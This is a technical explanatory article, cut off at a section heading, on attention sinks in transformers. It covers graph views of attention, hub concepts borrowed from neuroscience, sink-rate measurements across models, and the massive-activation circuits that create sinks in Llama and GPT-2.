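# Attention sinks as hubs in transformer attention graphs

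## Attention as a graph, and what a hub is

A transformer is a neural network that works on a list of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and small square patches in an image model. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token and revises that vector layer by layer. One token's vector can affect another's only through attention, a weighted average that each token takes over the tokens it may look at. In many trained transformers, many tokens put most of their weight on the same position, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first position in the text, and often has no meaning of its own. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) cites earlier work showing that in Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, nearly 80% of the units that compute attention have their sink on a meaningless marker placed before the text.

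If we draw tokens as points and attention weights as lines between them, the sink looks like the network's main hub. Neuroscientists look for information from different regions to come together at a brain's hubs. Whether the sink plays the same role in a transformer depends on what the lines carry, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

### One attention head, step by step

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with eight heads per layer. A head starts from the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine which tokens attend to which, and the value is what the head takes from a token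 it attends to.

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, fit the calculation for one reading token into five lines of pseudocode. Call the reader token i. The head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. That gives a score for each j. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into attention weights A_ij. The weights are never negative, and each reader's weights add up to one. The head's result for token i is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

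o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Another matrix maps o_i back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to token i's stream. Because this adds to the existing contents rather than replacing them, a head whose o_i is close to zero leaves the stream almost unchanged.

Three tokens are enough for a worked case. Let the first be a marker without content, the second "cats" and the third "sleep", and suppose that the scores of "sleep" against the three of them are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials come to about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Let the value vectors be v_1 = (0, 0.1), v_2 = (2, 1) and v_3 = (1, 3). Then

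o_3 = 0.7 × (0, 0.1) + 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 0.57)

The marker receives 70% of the attention but contributes only 0.07 to the output's second number and nothing to the first. If its value vector were (3, 0) instead, with the same attention weights, the output would be (2.6, 0.5), and most of it would come from the marker.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that an attention head's choice of which tokens to move information from is completely separable from its choice of what information to move. Queries and keys determine the first, and the value and output matrices determine the second. The two may well become correlated during training, but the attention formula doesn't require it.

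Because a token's attention weights must sum to one, a head has to distribute the full unit of weight even when nothing in the text matches the token's query. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks exist.

### The causal mask and the first token

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, and the exercise would be pointless if a token could read the answer. So each token may attend only to itself and to earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, the forbidden weight disappears, and the remaining ones still add up to one. This is the causal mask. With plausible weights for "cats" filled in, the whole toy head looks like this:

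| Reader | Weight on marker | Weight on "cats" | Weight on "sleep" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0.1) |
| "cats" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.4, 0.28) |
| "sleep" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.57) |
| Column total | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |

The first row holds for any causal head, trained or not, because the first token can attend only to itself. Lee (2025) observes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that other tokens never update the first token's vector. The vector changes from layer to layer only because the model transforms what was already there.

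Many models put a fixed "beginning of sequence" marker, the BOS token, in that place. Combine the two facts and something fairly strong follows. At any given layer, the vector of a BOS token in first position is the same whether a novel or a shopping list comes after it. It can influence every later token, and none of them can influence it. (Where a model has no BOS token, the first word takes the position, and its vector depends on that word but on nothing later.)

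Other transformers have no such mask. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, lets every token attend to every other, and Phuong and Hutter count this as its main architectural difference from the GPT models. Vision transformers usually work the same way, since an image has no future tokens to hide. In these bidirectional models, every position, including the first, can collect information from the whole input. They have sinks too. Su and colleagues list structural markers in BERT and plain background patches in vision transformers, along with first tokens and delimiters in causal language models. Even under a causal mask, a delimiter halfway through a text can collect information from everything before it. So the argument that a sink cannot contain any information about the rest of the input applies only to the first position of a causal model.

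### From weights to a graph

The table becomes a graph with tokens as nodes and weights as edges. Papers differ on which way the edges should point. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022), which classifies texts by the shape of BERT's attention graphs, draws an edge from token i to token j when i attends to j. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws it from j to i. Both conventions are sound because the first shows i attending to j and the second shows information moving from j to i.

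*Attention received* is the total weight pointing at a token, the sum of its column in the table. The marker receives 2.5 of the 3 units available, including the unit it has to give itself. (Bismuth divides by the number of tokens, which would make it 0.83.) An *information edge* is the link from the attended token to the token attending to it. In drawings like Perez and Reinauer's, arrows converge on a sink from all over the text, so it appears to accumulate information. Information edges point the other way, making the same token a sender with many outgoing edges. The sink's row, not its column, shows how much it takes in.

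Attention received also needs a baseline. If all three tokens spread their weight evenly over the positions the mask allows, the column totals would be 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The first token would have the highest total only because more tokens can attend to it.

Some analyses discard the direction of edges. For part of their work, Perez and Reinauer merge the two weights between each pair of tokens into one, for instance by taking the larger. Under a causal mask, the direction can still be recovered from the order of the tokens, but in BERT it is lost. *HalluZig* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, averages all heads in a layer and keeps only the heaviest edges. Averaging may be fine for a detector, but it is unhelpful here because each head has its own value matrix, so the averaged weight no longer corresponds to anything one token passes to another.

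A better edge weight would reflect what the receiver gets from the source. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a study of models that compose music, removes the contribution of source j from the vector of receiver i and records how much the vector shrinks, measured by the sum of its absolute entries. In the toy head, leaving aside the output matrix and assuming that the stream of "sleep" was (1, 1) beforehand, removing the marker's contribution shrinks the result by 0.07, removing that of "cats" by 0.6 and removing that of "sleep" itself by 0.4. As shares, these are 7%, 56% and 37%, where the attention weights were 70%, 20% and 10%, so the marker is no longer a hub. With the other value vector, (3, 0), the marker's share would be 68% and it would be a hub again. This measure captures only the size of a contribution, so a large vector that is the same in every text scores as high as an equally large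 one that changes with the text.

All of this concerns a single layer, but information can move between tokens over several layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes a popular way to track this, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020. Their method averages each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, so that half of every token's weight stays on itself (a stand-in for the residual stream), then multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. In the toy head, the marker's share of the weight for "sleep" is 0.35 over one layer. Over two such layers it is 0.58, because the marker also reaches "sleep" through "cats" and through the earlier state of "sleep" itself. Because the calculation uses only attention weights, it would still give 0.58 if the marker's value vector were exactly zero.

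### Hubs and integration hubs

A hub is a node with far more connections than usual for its network. In *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks*, Sporns, Honey and Kötter (2007) use maps of the pathways between regions of cat and macaque cortex. They start from regions whose degree, the total number of incoming and outgoing connections, is at least one standard deviation above the mean. In an attention graph, the attention a token receives can stand in for degree. The mean in the toy head is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.07, so the marker, which receives 2.5, is above the threshold of about 2.07.

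Interest in hubs comes from a stronger idea than high degree. An integration hub gathers information from many parts of a network and passes it on to many parts, and a node can have a high degree without doing both. *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks* describes a node's centrality as its capacity to influence or be influenced by others, so a node can be central by doing only one of these. Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012), in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, found that some of the best-connected regions of the macaque brain mostly attract signals and others mostly disperse them. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* counts incoming and outgoing connections separately and identifies 13 "driving hubs" by their outgoing connections alone.

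The looser definition does limited harm in cortex because most connections there run both ways. Sporns and colleagues found that 76% of pathways in their macaque data and 74% in the cat were reciprocal, so a region that sends to many others probably also receives input from many of them. Under a causal mask the share is zero, because a token like "cats" cannot attend to a later one like "sleep", even though "sleep" can attend to "cats". A token's high degree is therefore not good evidence that it integrates information in causal transformers, where attention sinks are best known.

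The first token of a causal model is the extreme case. It can reach every other token, which makes it what Wu and colleagues call a center node, but no path between two other tokens passes through it because no information edge leads into it from another token.

Any other position could be an integration hub, but checking this requires looking at more than one layer. A head computes a token's value vector from the residual stream as it was before that layer's attention, so the token can pass on what it collects only in a later layer. A single attention map covers one layer, so it can't show a token both collecting information and passing it on.

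### What a heavily attended token might send

A token that receives a lot of attention may send any of three things to the tokens that attend to it. It may send almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero, so a head can attend to it as a no-op that leaves the attending token almost unchanged. It may send a fixed signal, a sizeable vector that is the same or nearly the same for every input, so that the head in effect adds a constant. Or it may broadcast content that depends on the input.

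Researchers disagree about what sinks do. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, cites one line of work in which the first-token sink is an implicit no-op that regulates how much tokens mix, and another in which it is "not inert" and carries structured, global information. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it is uninformative as well as heavily attended, which nearly settles the question by definition. Defining sinks by the attention they receive alone leaves the question to experiment.

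The most-attended node in an attention graph can be nearly dispensable in one model and matter a good deal in another. Bismuth trained transformers on molecules, with atoms as tokens, and then cut all attention to the most-attended atom. In models with the usual dot-product scores, the resulting error was 1.00 to 1.22 times the error from cutting attention to a random atom. In a model called GRIT, which scores pairs of atoms by a different formula and rarely forms sinks, the ratio was about 2, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

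A cut of this kind shows whether the token matters, but not whether it carries a fixed signal or content, because removing either may do damage. Telling them apart requires changing the input and checking whether the value vector changes too. The answer may also differ between heads in the same model, because each head applies its own value matrix to the same residual stream. One head can reduce the token's vector to almost nothing while another turns it into a strong fixed signal. Of the three kinds of traffic, only content broadcast could make a sink an integration hub, and only if the content came from many parts of the input.

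## Which tokens receive the attention, and how much

Researchers saw attention concentrate on seemingly meaningless tokens several years before the pattern had a settled name. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured attention in all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments. Each segment had two consecutive paragraphs, with a separator token after each. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token input, the two separators would together get 1/64 of it.

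Heads in early layers favoured the classification marker, heads in the middle layers favoured the separators, and heads in the deepest layers favoured periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest that the reason might be how regularly these tokens appear in training. The classification marker and the separators are in every input and are never hidden, while periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

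Vig and Belinkov described the same pattern in 2019 in GPT-2, which has a causal mask, unlike BERT. They called it "null attention", according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink". Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Tokens attended mostly to their recent neighbours in the first two layers, and heavily to the first token in every later layer.

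In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao explains that the name comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that receives flow but has no outgoing edges. If edges run from the attending token to the attended one, the first token of a causal model is a sink, apart from its loop to itself. If edges follow the flow of information instead, it is a source, so the name is easy to misread as a claim about where information goes. BERT's separator tokens don't meet the strict definition with edges in either direction, because they can attend to any other token.

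### Counting sinks

A model can have thousands of heads, so comparing models by looking at attention maps is impractical. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. For a text of T tokens, it averages the weight that position k receives from all the tokens that may attend to it, which under a causal mask are token k and those after it:

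α_k = (Σ_{i=k}^{T} A_ik) / (T − k + 1)

A head has a sink at position k if α_k is above a threshold ε. The *sink rate* is the share of the model's heads with a sink at k, averaged over a set of texts. For the first token, α_1 is the attention it receives divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.83 in the toy head.

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3, which is fairly strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. They compared models at a fixed length of 64 tokens because the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, especially at high thresholds.

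Part of this dependence on length is plain arithmetic. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the positions that the mask allows, the first token receives on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

of each token's attention. This is about 21% for T = 16, 7.4% for T = 64, 5.2% for T = 100 and 0.4% for T = 2,048. For the three tokens of the toy head it is 61%, so at a threshold of 0.3 even a completely indifferent head would count as having a sink.

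*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) reports high sink rates for texts that repeat one token 16 times, using a threshold of 0.2. The sinks disappear with longer texts or higher thresholds. The even share at that length is 0.21, which is above the threshold, so no sink is needed to explain the result. Gu and colleagues usually set the threshold at about four times the even share, a reasonable margin.

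Su and colleagues' survey describes a different criterion, under which a token is a sink if it receives more than τ times as much attention as the average token. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1, and no token can receive more than T, the number of tokens in the text. The survey gives 1,000 as an example of τ. With that threshold, no head can have a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so a claim that a model "has sinks" means little without the threshold and the text length.

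### How large the sinks are

Using a threshold of 0.3 and 64-token sequences, Gu and colleagues measured first-token sink rates of 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Instruction tuning barely changed the rates in the Llama models but lowered Mistral's to 88%.

The content of the text matters little. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text, including legal documents, computer code and emails, and found almost the same rates for all of them. Sequences of randomly chosen tokens still gave 70% in GPT2-XL, 75% in Mistral and about 90% in the two Llama models. Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, did find differences in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, with the first token drawing the most attention in short texts and the least in code. The length dependence alone would produce the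 result for short texts. In all three families, Khalil found that the first token attracts far more attention than the next few do.

Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold for Llama 3.1. At 0.8, a head counts only if the BOS token receives more than four fifths of its attention on average. They ran 170 prompts through three sizes of the model:

| Model | Heads | Sink rate at threshold 0.8 | Heads below the threshold |
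|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

Larger models devote a larger share of their heads to the sink. They also have more heads overall, so the number of heads left over still grows: the 405B model has about six times as many below the threshold as the 8B model. (The last column is calculated from the other two.)

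Barbero and colleagues also describe the result for the largest model as almost 80% of the attention going to the BOS token, but the sink rate counts heads. If 78% of heads give the token at least 0.8 of their attention, its average share over all heads is at least 63% and could be as high as 96%. Even 63% is far more than the roughly 1% it would receive if attention were spread evenly in a prompt of 512 tokens.

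Such figures depend heavily on the threshold. Llama-3-8B has a sink in 99% of its heads at a threshold of 0.3, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B has one in 46% at 0.8. The prompts also differed, but many heads in these models probably fall between the two thresholds, sending a third or a half of their attention to the first token and dividing the rest among the other tokens, so they also process the text.

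Sinks are also unevenly distributed across layers. Gu and colleagues found them weaker in the early layers of most models, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' maps of Llama-2-7B. Su and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that sinks build up steadily through the intermediate and deep layers. Barbero and colleagues' plots of Llama 3.1 fit that summary less well, because heads in the middle layers give less of their attention to the sink.

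### Position or token

The first token of a text is usually a BOS token, so a sink at the start could be due to the position, the token, or both. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks and found that the model still attended heavily to those positions. They concluded that position matters more than meaning. But line breaks also tend to become sinks elsewhere in a text, so the choice of token may have contributed to the result. Gu and colleagues' experiments with random sequences are better evidence that the first token needs no particular meaning.

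Barbero and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training models of about 120 million parameters from scratch on 30 billion tokens each. They measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 on texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. One model was trained without a special marker fixed in first place. It still formed a sink on the first token, whatever that token was, with a sink rate of 65%. Another model always had BOS in first place during training and learned to rely on it. Its sink rate was 91% with BOS present and 0.05% with an ordinary word in its place, and its prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when BOS was missing.

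In a third variant, BOS marked the start of every document, and tokens could attend only within their own document. This model had a sink rate of 83% with BOS and 50% without, so it had apparently learned to use both the token and the position. How much a model relies on each depends on how consistently the two occurred together in training.

The sink can form after the first position if the same token always appears there during training. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with a fixed token in position 1, 2 or 3. The sink formed on that token, with sink rates of 74%, 69% and 70% respectively, and at most 0.01% at the other positions they checked. Without a fixed token, the rate at the first position was 18%. When they filled the first two positions with random tokens during training, the sink moved mostly to the second position.

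The sink can move only a limited distance from the first token. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed mask token at various positions during training. When it was near the beginning, for example in second place, it attracted the attention that would have gone to the first token. When it was at about position 16 or later, the first token became the sink again. One likely reason is that the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the fifteen tokens before position 16 have to put their attention somewhere else.

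However, a token doesn't become a sink just because it is the earliest one that later tokens can attend to. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each token could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. The sink stayed on the first token of the whole text, and tokens too far along to attend to it typically did not concentrate their attention on the earliest token in their window instead.

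#### Moving BOS in finished models

Kiya and colleagues tested already trained models on 100 Wikipedia texts, each 64 tokens long. They swapped BOS with the token in position 16 and, in a separate test, left BOS out. The sink rates below use a threshold of 0.3. The swap does not apply to Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, because their texts don't normally start with BOS.

| Model | Position 1, BOS there | Position 1, no BOS in text | Position 1, BOS moved to 16 | Position 16, BOS moved there |
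|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 92% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 3% | 17% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | – | 82% | – | – |
| Pythia-1B | – | 73% | – | – |

In the two Llama models, BOS becomes a sink wherever it is placed, and so does whichever token replaces it at the start. The two figures for Llama-2-7B add up to well over 100%, so at least two thirds of its heads have both sinks at once. If attention were spread evenly, position 16 would receive only about 3% of the attention from the tokens that can attend to it, so the sink there isn't an artefact of the measure.

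In Mistral, by contrast, the sink depends on the BOS token, and little attention remains on the first position when BOS is removed. Barbero and colleagues' small model behaved similarly when it was trained with BOS always in first position. Mistral's behavior would make sense if its training texts were arranged the same way.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran a similar test and drew a stronger conclusion, that the sink is anchored to the token. They moved BOS to position 8, counting from zero, in texts of 256 tokens. They measured the average attention from the strongest head in a layer, so their numbers can't be compared directly with sink rates. BOS received 0.92 at its new position in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. But the start of the text still received 0.59 in Llama, which looks like the double sink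 that Kiya and colleagues found.

The stronger conclusion rests on a test in which Ruscio and colleagues replaced BOS with a random, uncommon token. In Llama-3.2-1B, attention to the start fell below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% sink rate of Llama-3.2-3B without BOS. The models differ in size, the texts differ in length, and an uncommon token may behave differently from an ordinary first word. Neither experiment shows which of these is responsible. The test is uninformative for Mistral because the start received 0.27 in the normal setup and the only figure for the altered one is "below 0.40". Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, had a full-strength sink (1.00) on whatever token came first. On balance, BOS alone seems enough to produce a sink in every model where someone has moved it, and the first position alone is enough in most models but not in Mistral.

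#### What marks the first position

In a text that repeats a single token, the tokens differ only in position. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate dropped to zero in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on such texts, but stayed at 62% in GPT2-XL.

The difference comes from how the models represent position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer, so the first of 64 identical words starts out different from the rest. Llama and Mistral use position only when computing the scores between queries and keys. In these models, identical tokens have identical value vectors, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The tokens therefore leave the first layer still identical, and the same happens in each later layer, so no token becomes distinct enough to be the sink.

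GPT2-XL adds a learned position vector to each token, so Gu and colleagues could change a token's position vector without changing its place in the text. In texts of one repeated token, they swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5. The sink rate fell from 62% to 1.4% at position 1 and rose to 58% at position 5. Swaps with other positions up to 25 gave rates of at least 50% at the new position, which shows that the sink in this model follows the vector for position 1.

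### Sinks later in the text

Some sinks occur in the middle of a text. Gu and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues that found them on periods, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning. These tokens vary from model to model and have no fixed positions. Su and colleagues mention both delimiters and words that contribute more to a sentence's structure than to its content.

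In Transformer-XL, an older language model, the main sinks are delimiters and other special tokens, not the first token. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its training. Transformer-XL reads text in blocks and keeps the previous block's stored vectors available, so the first token of a block usually has others before it and nothing distinguishes it. BERT's separators and punctuation are also sinks with no tie to the first position. Both examples suggest that a model will use another common, dependable token as a sink when the start of the text isn't a reliable choice.

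The usual sink rate is badly suited to finding these later sinks because it tests one position at a time. A period may be in position 9 of one text and position 23 of the next, so averaging across texts dilutes the attention it receives. Clark and colleagues avoided this by adding up attention by token type instead of position. A threshold can also miss a head that divides its attention between several sinks. If BOS and three periods each receive 0.2, they take up 80% of the head's attention, yet none of them passes a threshold of 0.3. A low sink rate for the first token therefore doesn't prove that a head attends to meaningful words.

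## How a token becomes a sink

Models learn in training to favour the first token or a period, a preference that no term in the attention formula builds in. Researchers can trace how it works from layer to layer in a trained model, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) did for the Llama and Qwen families of language models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

Each layer in these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard length, and adds its output to the original stream. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm.

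### From one large number to a constant key

In Llama-2-7B, the sink begins in the feed-forward block of the second of 32 layers. For a few tokens, almost always the first one or a delimiter, this block produces extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few channels (entries of the token's vector). These values always occur in the same channels and in nearly the same proportions.

The block computes

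FFN(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

It multiplies its input h by two matrices, applies the function SiLU to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix maps the product back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Since both factors grow with h, their product can grow with its square. Sun and colleagues approximate the output in an affected channel k as

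λ_k (s · h)²

Here s is a direction that all the affected channels nearly share, and λ_k is far larger for these channels than for others. The input has a standard length, so the result depends on its direction. Most tokens have almost no component along s, but a token that points along s gets an enormous output.

This approximation treats SiLU as the identity function. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this roughly true in only one of the six models they tested, Llama-2-7B. They attribute the effect to a single input channel instead. In Llama-3.2-1B, that channel had a value of 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other four tokens. In their derivation, too, the output grows with the square of the input, so the two accounts differ more on the details of the block than on its effect.

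Mao and colleagues then overwrote the channel for the first token of ten sentences and measured attention in the next layer. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the first token's average share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, and the massive activations disappeared. At any value from −2.5 upwards, including zero and the values that ordinary tokens have, the share stayed near 0.89. Other channels must therefore also help to distinguish the first token.

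Once the large values are in the residual stream, they persist through the middle layers, whose contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 then cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. This timing fits the attention maps by Xiao and colleagues, in which the sink is missing from the first two layers and present in all later ones.

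The next attention block reads a normalised copy of the token's vector, with each entry divided by the root mean square of all the entries. If a vector has 4,096 channels, one of which is 1,000 while the rest are 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 15.7, so the large entry becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06 in magnitude. A second vector with the same large entry but unrelated signs elsewhere ends up almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.996. The entries that distinguish the two tokens are still there, but they are tiny compared with the one the tokens share.

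A key is this normalised vector multiplied by the head's key matrix, so the sink's key depends almost entirely on the few matrix entries that belong to the massive channels. That key is therefore nearly the same for every prompt. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the largest entry of the normalised vector in the third layer of Llama-2-7B was about 260 times the average size. They also traced the massive activation to the same second-layer block as Sun and colleagues did. Like Mao and colleagues, they single out hidden unit 7890 within that block.

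Whether a head has a sink then depends on its queries. Sun and colleagues found that in a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries are no closer to the sink's key, and attention depends on the content of the text.

### Why a short key can win

It would be natural to guess that the sink wins because its vector is so long. Gu and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3-8B. The first token's residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys are much shorter. The score before scaling is

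q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

where θ is the angle between query and key. A short key can therefore get a high score if it points in nearly the same direction as the query.

Suppose a query and the ordinary keys all have length 20, and each ordinary key has a cosine of 0.05 with the query. Each ordinary key's dot product with the query is then 20, while a sink key with length 8 and a cosine of 0.6 has a dot product of 96. In a head with 128 dimensions, the model divides both by √128, which leaves a gap of about 6.7. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so the sink gets more than 800 times the weight of an ordinary token. Against 63 ordinary tokens, it would receive about 93% of the attention. Gu and colleagues measured the same combination of a small product of lengths and a large cosine in the real model.

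### How the model recognises the first position

The first token gets this special key only if the second-layer feed-forward block can distinguish it from the other tokens. Llama has no position vectors to help with this, only rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Kiya and colleagues tested whether the rotation applied by rotary position encoding marks the first token. In texts without a BOS token, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink rate barely changed, going from 93.1% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 81.7% to 79.3% in Qwen2-7B. The queries kept their original rotation, so this test alone doesn't fully rule out rotary encoding. Gu and colleagues' small models provide most of the missing evidence. One trained with no position encoding had a sink rate of 20%, compared with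 18% for the same design with rotary encoding.

The causal mask is a better explanation for why the first token becomes a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output comes from its own value vector alone, with nothing lost to averaging. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which cancels much of what is particular to each of them.

If this is the signal, then any token that attends only to itself should become a sink. Kiya and colleagues forced the token in position 16 to do so, again without BOS. Its sink rate rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral it rose only from 4% to 15%. When Li and colleagues did the same to a token in the middle of a text, it became a sink in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

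Kiya and colleagues also separated the effect of a token attending to itself from the effect of its having an unmixed value. In a text that repeats one token, every position has an unmixed value even though attention is spread out. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position in such a text developed massive activations. When the third token was different, they appeared at the first two positions and subsided afterwards. These results were reliable in three of five models, but in Mistral and Pythia they depended on the tokens chosen.

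#### Length or direction

It is less clear which property of an unmixed value the feed-forward block responds to. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, point to length. They assume that all value vectors have length one and share a component of size α in a common direction. If a token mixes them with weights p_j, the expected squared length of the result is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ_j p_j²

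For the first token the sum is 1, so the squared length is 1. With α² = 0.4 and equal weights on four tokens, the squared length is 0.55. Peng and colleagues found a gradual decline of this kind in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the average length was 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second and 0.66 for the ninth. The difference between the first two tokens seems too small to explain why only the first becomes a sink.

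An experiment by Li and colleagues also counts against the explanation based on length. They calculated the average value vector in each layer and moved one token's attention output further from it, and that token became a sink. No sink formed when they scaled the output up without changing its direction. The block therefore seems to respond mainly to how far the output is from the average. Peng and colleagues also found that the first token's output keeps a more consistent direction, which fits this experiment better than the part of their account about length.

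#### BOS and delimiters

A BOS token gives the model another way to identify the first position, because its initial vector is always the same. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Llama-3.2-1B, the sink rate fell from 90% to 79% over all layers, but from the third layer onwards the rates were almost equal, at 92% and 91%. The model needs two layers to identify the first position by its unmixed value, and BOS lets it identify that position sooner.

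Without BOS, Mistral loses its sink and doesn't recover it in later layers. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which stops later tokens from attending to the start of the text. However, the windowed models that Gu and colleagues trained kept their sink on the first token, so the window can't be the whole reason.

Delimiters may become sinks in a similar way. According to Sun and colleagues, periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in many early heads, whatever comes before them, so their values stay nearly unmixed. Kiya and colleagues consider it an open question whether this explains the sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text.

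### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has position vectors, and its sink depends on them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds the same learned vector b, the query bias, to every query in a head. The score for attending to token j therefore includes the term b · k_j, where k_j is that token's key. This term is the same whichever token is attending. It is unusually large for the first token, so it raises the first token's score by the same large amount for every later token.

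The large term comes from the position vector for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward block turns this vector into a signal with massive values in three channels, and the key matrices map that signal to a key that points in the direction of the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of each text. Evenly spread attention would give about 0.03.

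| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.02 |
| Processed position signals of places 1 and 2 swapped | 0.04 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.56 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.56 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.25 |
| Feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.28 |
| Key weights for the three massive channels set to zero | 0.37 |
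| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.56 |

In GPT-2, the sink requires the position signal but does not depend on which token is in that position. Removing the query bias or the three channels' key weights leaves much of the sink in place, so other factors must also contribute.

No part of this circuit is universal. Llama has no query bias, other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks, and Gu and colleagues found them in transformers without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds a sink from whatever components are available. Ran-Milo has separately proved that certain tasks require a sink under softmax. Still, in both the Llama and GPT-2 circuits, an early feed-forward block writes a few massive values into the first token, which gives it a constant key, and the queries of other tokens share a component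 that points towards that key.

### What strengthens, moves or removes a sink in training

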